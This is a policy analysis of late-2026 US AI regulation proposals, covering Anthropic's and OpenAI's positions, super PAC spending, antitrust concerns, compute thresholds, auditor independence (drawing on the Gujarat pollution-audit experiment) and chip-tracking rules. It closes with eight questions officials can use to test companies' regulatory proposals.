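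| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Agencies, or testers they license |
| When the government can block a model | A court finds a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Safety and security lag behind the model's abilities, even during training |
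| State safety laws | Mostly overridden | Mostly free to go further |

Between the draft and the essay, safety advocates attacked the draft, and Democrats won both houses of Congress, which made a strong bill more likely to get a hearing. Amodei may also have become more worried. The draft is stronger evidence of what Anthropic would accept, because its staff wrote it as legal text and gave it privately to lawmakers, while an essay commits nobody to particular wording. A revised bill that matched the essay would be better evidence than either.

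A President who favours light regulation would still have to sign the law, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects a veto threat to limit what the new Congress can pass. A company can ask for strict rules at little risk if it thinks lawmakers won't enact them, so the essay's strictness alone proves little.

### Did the developers slow down first?

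When Amodei first called for a slower pace, in September, the White House adviser David Sacks replied that developers could simply slow down. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, quotes Sacks as telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The challenge is fair because a company can show it is serious about a proposal by following it.

Anthropic has done part of what it proposes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and the evaluators have since started work. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is also moving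 more than 100 people to safety and security work, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models.

Anthropic's own version of the speed limit, the centrepiece of the plan, is much weaker than the proposed legal one. The company will wait 14 days, not 60 to 90, before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and it calls this an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) finds the offer wholly inadequate. It optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case Anthropic's wait would add 84 days in all, compared with 360 to 540 for the proposed legal wait.

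Amodei attributes the gap to competition. He notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long wait by one of them would mostly hand the lead to another. A law would bind every developer, so it would address the same problem of trust that safety floors for both companies solve in Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model. This argument supports the law, but a company could also use it to excuse almost any small voluntary step. The six-week delay is more persuasive, because a developer that delays loses time in a close race.

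Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose about 7% on news of the delay. Investors may have found the delay reassuring, or they may have been responding to something else. The rise weakens any claim that the announcement was a financial sacrifice, but it doesn't show that Anthropic delayed the model to please investors.

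OpenAI has also acted, but it has asked for less. It paused the training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. Their essay included no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, although in 2023 Altman had wanted an agency that could revoke licences.

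### Political money

Brockman is also a founding backer of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI and many start-ups, backed it as well. The network began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

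The largest network on the other side, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Meta financed its own groups for state elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to the analysis of campaign finance records in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. They spent $21.3 million of that (42%) supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. He lost in June. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although it had $34 million in cash. It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules.

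The spending did not produce a Congress friendly to the industry. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which had spent money to bring about that outcome, called it a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Bores's defeat may still discourage other state lawmakers from writing such bills, though nobody can say how many votes the money changed.

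Brockman spent his own money, not OpenAI's, and OpenAI welcomed the final RAISE Act. Still, funding a campaign against the author of one of the few laws that set binding limits on AI is hard to reconcile with calling for such limits. Anthropic's donation to Public First is consistent with its public position. But Anthropic was circulating its own bill at the time and would also have benefited from Public First's success, so the donation shows support for regulation in general, not for any particular level of strictness.

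### The antitrust suit

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business, now called SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the chief executives' public support for a slower pace amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

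The economic worry is serious because competitors that agree to delay better products can save money on research without losing their market position, while customers wait. Amodei had argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This does not establish that there was an agreement. American courts generally require more than similar behaviour to prove one, and competitors often react quickly to one another in public.

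The law also treats joint lobbying differently from a private deal. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railways had not broken antitrust law when they campaigned together for restrictions on trucks. Developers therefore face less antitrust risk if they ask Congress to mandate a slowdown than if they agree on one among themselves. This rule protects the public's access to their advice, but it also means that antitrust law won't stop companies from lobbying for legislation that raises their rivals' costs.

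Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey in November, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let companies share test results and security methods while leaving agreements on prices or release dates open to challenge.

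### Who falls under each threshold

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that outside tests and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models can't. Sacks co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so he also has a commercial interest, but his claim can be checked against the proposals.

| Proposal | Which developers it covers |
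|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; costly adaptations |
| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act as signed | Close to SB 53, with the same revenue line |
| Anthropic's October draft | Training above 10²⁵ operations, according to Sacks |
| Amodei's November plan | Companies at or near the frontier |

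His charge doesn't fit the state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Fixed costs do burden small companies most, but both laws exempt developers with revenue under $500 million from most of their requirements.

His complaint about the October draft is stronger because of what computing costs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. If it achieves 40% of that and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ cost about $140 million. A well-funded start-up can afford $14 million, and the price keeps falling. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025.

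SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering only models that exceeded both the computing threshold and $100 million in cost. A revenue threshold has a similar effect. Anthropic could have copied either from California, but its draft reportedly used a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This is the best evidence for the charge of entrenchment, though it doesn't prove intent, since the EU also uses 10²⁵.

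The November plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes, so it would not cover most makers of small custom models. Some safety advocates think that is a weakness, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards. The plan could be much harder on frontier developers that publish their models for download, which could hardly comply if an agency required strong protection against misuse or theft above some level of ability. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from such a rule because they mostly sell access to models on servers they control. The rule would also address a real danger, since nobody can recall a downloaded model.

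The effect of the speed limit depends on how lawmakers write it. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and the law imposes a 75-day wait only on a model more powerful than any before it. Only the leader has to wait, so its lead shrinks to about two weeks. If the law instead compares each model with the same company's previous one, both wait and the leader stays three months ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The first version would therefore slow Anthropic more than its rivals, while the second would protect its lead.

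People who don't sell AI models have proposed similar ideas. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures, the research group Kokotajlo now leads, treats pacing as control over when developers may build AI above a given capability. That agreement is a reason not to dismiss capability thresholds just because Anthropic wants them, but it doesn't show where to set them.

### Who would sell the tests

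If outside tests were compulsory, AI companies would need testers to comply with the law, and few testers exist. METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, is a non-profit and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Other testers are start-ups that charge, and auditing firms could enter the market if a law created enough work.

Anthropic's October draft would have let developers choose and pay their evaluators, provided the pay did not depend on the result. That condition would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

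An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that warning. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles, when 59% did. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

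An AI law could copy all of those changes. Developers could pay into a fund, and an agency could choose the tester and repeat a sample of the tests. Rechecking an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, because experts still disagree about what a good test is. There may also be too few testers to assign them at random. Amodei's November plan would at least have the government conduct the tests or license the testers. The plan's embedded evaluators resemble bank supervisors less closely, because bank supervisors work for public agencies and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic invited its current evaluators and could presumably send them away.

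Licensing could also limit competition among testers. If only a few held licences, they could charge high prices and lobby to keep others out, and existing testers with good contacts at the large developers would be the most likely to get them. Clear criteria that any competent newcomer could meet would reduce that risk.

### Legal protection for certified companies

Some proposals would give legal protection to developers who pass an outside check. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The non-profit Fathom promoted the idea, but lawmakers did not pass the bill that year. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI suggested that companies working with the federal government might receive liability protection, including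 relief from state rules on the security of frontier models.

Supporters sensibly argue that protecting certified developers from lawsuits would give companies a reason to volunteer for checks, and would let start-ups that can't afford years of litigation know in advance what counts as careful enough. But the protection would be worth most to the companies with the most to lose from lawsuits. Developers would also press testers harder to grant such a valuable certificate, and people injured by a danger the test missed would lose their claims.

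In his November essay, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability", a view Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That rule would expose Anthropic to lawsuits, so this part of its proposal goes against its own interest. Courts could still treat a good test result as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that a developer took reasonable care.

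## How officials can test a company's proposal

Amodei's position on liability is unusual because it could cost Anthropic money. Most proposals suit the company that makes them, and an official may have only weeks to decide whether a proposal would also suit the public. Carpenter's standard of proof for capture is little help at that stage because it can only be applied once a rule exists. Eight practical questions are more useful, and officials should put them to a proposal's opponents as well as its supporters.

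### Eight questions

Questions 1 to 5 are about what the rule would do. Questions 6 to 8 are about how far to trust the company, which matters when officials can't check its claims themselves.

1. Has anyone without a stake tested the technology? A vendor can choose which of its own tests to publish. Officials need the method, the full results, the name of whoever paid and, for a security measure, an attempt by skilled people to defeat it. Expert opinion can easily pass for a test. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available, which is worth knowing but doesn't reveal how many smugglers it would miss.

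2. Can several companies supply it without one company's permission? SawStop's and Rambus's patents show why this matters. Officials need a list of patents and pending applications, and a binding offer to license all of them. A long list of suppliers can mislead if they all depend on one company's component or certificate.

3. What would it cost a large company and a small one? Officials should ask for the fixed cost and the cost per unit separately. If a compulsory test costs $2 million per model, it takes 0.02% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion and 4% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. An exemption fixes that, but it leaves a gap if small developers can also build dangerous models.

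4. Who would hold the data and the keys? Whoever holds them may be able to watch customers, shut out rivals or switch off machines. Design documents should state who can read, change and revoke each item. Powers can also grow after a rule passes. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, paired proof of a chip's location with time-limited licences, and whoever renewed those licences would gain a power that a location check alone doesn't give.

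5. Which cheaper alternative did the company leave out? A company tends to propose what it sells or already does, so officials should ask its opponents to name an alternative and estimate its cost. The alternative may be cheaper only because it does less. Blade guards cost less than SawStop's device, but in most of the table saw injuries the guard was not in use.

6. Does the company say the same in private and in public? Meeting notes, released records and leaked drafts can answer this. Officials can also ask for a private claim in writing, which Congressman Foster never got from Nvidia, and put it in the docket. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a change of mind, and a company whose papers never leak will look more consistent than it is.

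7. Would the company support the rule if a rival supplied the technology? A "yes" costs nothing, so officials need a better test than asking. They can rewrite the requirement as a result, such as detecting 95% of relocated chips within a week, and see who still supports it. A company that drops out may be protecting its sales, or it may think the target is badly chosen.

8. Has the company already bound itself? If it has, the measure is probably affordable, at least for that company. Newsroom America reports that Foster did not ask Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting tracking voluntarily, though their answer might have been informative. A useful commitment has a penalty for breaking it and an outsider who can confirm that the company keeps it. But a company may refuse to act alone because its competitors would take its customers, which is a reason for a law.

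### Two proposals

The table applies the questions to the chip tracking that GeoComply and other compliance suppliers are calling for, and to the mandatory outside testing that AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have called for.

| Question | Chip tracking | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent test | Not yet, against owners who hide chips | Partly; methods are still immature |
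| 2. Several suppliers | Yes for inspections; signals need the chipmaker's help | Few qualified testers |
| 3. Cost by size | Uncertain until Commerce picks a mechanism | Fair with a revenue threshold, poor with a low compute threshold |
| 4. Data and keys | Uncertain | Poor; developers decide what testers see |
| 5. Cheaper alternative | Short-notice inspections, at least for large sites | Incident reports and published safety plans, which show less |
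| 6. Private and public | No known conflict, on thin evidence | Conflict in Anthropic's case |
| 7. Rival as supplier | Some sign of support | No in Anthropic's October draft, closer to yes in November |
| 8. Already bound | Fits sellers badly | Partly, and a developer can withdraw |

For chip tracking, officials still lack the most important test, one that measures how often a signal check would miss a hidden chip and how often it would wrongly flag an honest owner. Even the bill's lead sponsors concede that "no tool is foolproof" in a letter that Senator Cotton's office published.

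It is unclear what data the rule would collect, because it could become broader than its supporters describe. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an article against the bill, warns that the version current in March raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", or checks on what customers use their chips for. GeoComply's case for location checks doesn't justify checking workloads. Foreign buyers may react before the rule's scope is settled. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report in which China's regulator alleges that the chips can be shut down remotely as well as tracked. A rule that limited the data to a chip's identity and distance, and barred remote shutdown, would address most of this concern.

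The six shipment-tracking companies do better than expected on question 7. They endorsed the bill in June 2026, three months after a House committee changed it to let Commerce accept audits alone. Their support therefore didn't depend on a guaranteed sale, although they may have expected Commerce to choose tracking. Question 8 hardly applies to them, because they wouldn't have to obey the rule. The nearest equivalent would be a published price, or a refund when a check fails.

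Their opponents also have to answer these questions. By Foster's account, Nvidia does badly on question 6. ITI proposed a study of location verification as an alternative, but a study without a deadline would suit ITI's members whatever the study found. Rehman proposes inspections at random or at very short notice, which Commerce could begin at large sites without new technology. Commerce should probably start those inspections and run a trial of signals before requiring them on every chip.

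The main weakness of outside testing is limited access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often see only a model's answers, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the tests. Testers rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. They also need the developer's goodwill to test its next model, which gives them a reason to soften criticism.

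Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they would gain from compulsory audits and better access. That calls for some caution, although they also acknowledge weaknesses in their own field. They write that testers' results are hard to compare because their methods differ, and that outsiders often can't reproduce the results. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of the most capable models. If a law required every developer to buy a test tomorrow, many would get a poor one. A legal duty to open models and records to qualified testers may be more useful at first than a duty to hire them.

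On question 6, Anthropic's October draft and Amodei's November plan conflict over who may test models. OpenAI contradicted itself in public when it opposed the California bill that included the audits Altman had asked for. Both records are reasons for officials to write the details themselves, especially who chooses the tester, but not reasons to reject testing.

### What happens when companies stop choosing their auditors

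The best evidence on that detail is an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). For half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees, rechecked their readings without warning and, in the second year, tied their pay to accuracy. In the other half, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, and the four changes cut that share by 23 percentage points. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ from one another), with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

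Gujarat already had rules to keep its auditors honest. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Governments usually write safeguards like these into audit laws, but in Gujarat they failed while plants chose and paid their auditors. Some auditors worked in both halves of the experiment at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new system applied, so the gain came from the system rather than from finding more honest people.

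The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Officials who want the same result therefore have a reason to copy all four, although pollution limits in one Indian state are very different from rules for AI models.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators, and that AI companies be required to buy services from one of them. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer. The proposal relies on competition between the private regulators to produce better methods. But in Gujarat, auditors competed on price until they typically charged less for an audit than the required measurements cost to take, so some were probably skipping measurements. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, governments would check whether the private regulators achieve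 the required results, but officials could do that only if they could measure the results themselves.

### Institutions that can supply the answers

Governments therefore need engineers of their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and Brundage and colleagues single out this work as an example of deeper access. Even in the deepest arrangements that they knew of in January 2026, testers received only access through the ordinary software interface, some internal documents and model reasoning, versions of a model with fewer safeguards, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Developers take part voluntarily. The EU AI Office has a stronger position because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models itself.

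Wei and colleagues say that government and civil society urgently need technical capacity, and they suggest better pay and careers for regulators. It also matters who pays the technical staff. Companies have helped fund such staff in Congress, and one interviewee said the extra expertise sometimes made offices less likely to pursue the most extreme regulation. That could reflect better judgement or the funder's influence, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

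Declarations of interest are an easier remedy, and Birhane and colleagues want them in rulemaking as well as at conferences and in journals. Tran and colleagues found that 55.8% of 779 commenters on AI dockets had cited their own organisation's work at least once, so a form that covered only self-citation would flag more than half of them. A more useful form would have commenters list any of their products or patents that the rule affects and state who funded the research they cite.

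Trade associations should also name the members that paid for or drafted a filing. Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of equal length, associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of individual businesses and government documents at 2.3 times. They suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave legal sources to their associations. An official who doesn't know which company was behind an association's filing might think it more neutral than a company's own.

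Disclosure alone probably won't do much. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules could curb industry influence enough. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly, while another thought existing US laws on lobbyists and foreign agents were effective because the government enforces them strictly. These are opinions, and the study did not measure the effect of disclosure.

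Paid places for civil society would help when only companies can afford to take part, a problem that declarations don't solve. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the period before anyone drafts a law was potentially the most important, because the law's shape is set then. Money for public-interest groups would therefore be most useful before a comment period opens. More participants can slow the work down, though, and direct evidence that paid seats change rules is scarce. Birhane and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that climate activism shifts public opinion and media coverage, and moderate evidence that it influences voting, but this supports public campaigns rather than seats on standards committees.

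Trials can settle the questions that declarations and extra seats can't. The amendment that the House Rules Committee published would have Commerce consult experts in hardware security, privacy and related fields, and report to Congress within 210 days. A consultation will not measure error rates, but a modest experiment could:

- Commerce leaves 1,500 chips in known places on ordinary networks. If none fails the check, the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.2%, since a rate that high would produce at least one failure 95% of the time.
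- A hired team moves another 60 chips and tries to hide the move. If the check catches all 60, the miss rate is probably below 5%, by the same reasoning.

Both calculations assume that one chip's failure doesn't make another's more likely, so the chips should be in many different networks. The team also has to be skilled, because catching 60 clumsy attempts is little evidence that a state-backed smuggler would be caught.

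The EU's supervised sandboxes mostly show whether a company's product can meet a rule, not whether the rule works. A trial of the rule itself also needs a fixed end date, or the rule's opponents can use the trial to postpone the decision indefinitely.

Review dates would force agencies to compare their forecasts with what happened. Harrington and colleagues found that such forecasts are often wrong, and a scheduled review would let an agency correct a rule based on one. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major change to a model. But a scheduled review also gives companies a date to lobby around. Lawmakers can limit that by deciding in advance what happens if nobody acts. If the rule lapses, its opponents benefit from delay, and if it continues, companies that sell compliance services do.

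There is little evidence for most of these measures. Wei and colleagues call their remedies preliminary. Birhane and colleagues write that their data can't show whether the conduct they counted affected regulation, so the study can't show that preventing that conduct would improve the rules. Only the change in who chooses, pays and checks the auditor is supported by an experiment.

### The cost of suspicion

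An official who distrusted everyone with something to gain would have rejected DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol. Wei and colleagues worried that their own study might encourage such distrust, and they caution readers against concluding that companies have already captured AI policy. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because companies make them when it suits their interests.

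Groups that don't sell AI can also have commercial interests in how it is regulated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, healthcare, finance, lawyers and the media among the established groups whose income AI could threaten. If a doctors' association asked for a rule that a physician must approve every AI diagnosis, officials should ask it the same eight questions they would ask GeoComply or OpenAI.

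Questions 1 to 5 are about the rule's effects, so the answers would mostly be the same if a charity had proposed it. They tend to lead to amendments more than rejections. Question 2, for example, would have led officials towards a binding licence for SawStop's patents rather than towards dropping the saw rule. Questions 6 to 8 are about the company itself, so their answers can count unfairly against a good idea. An official who has reliable independent tests can give those answers little weight.

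Asking all eight questions also takes time, and chips can go missing while officials wait for answers. How many questions officials ask before acting should depend on how hard the decision would be to undo. Commerce could start short-notice inspections after two or three answers and stop if the inspections find nothing. A proposal to require a circuit in every exported chip should have to pass all eight questions first, because the circuit would stay there for the life of the chip.
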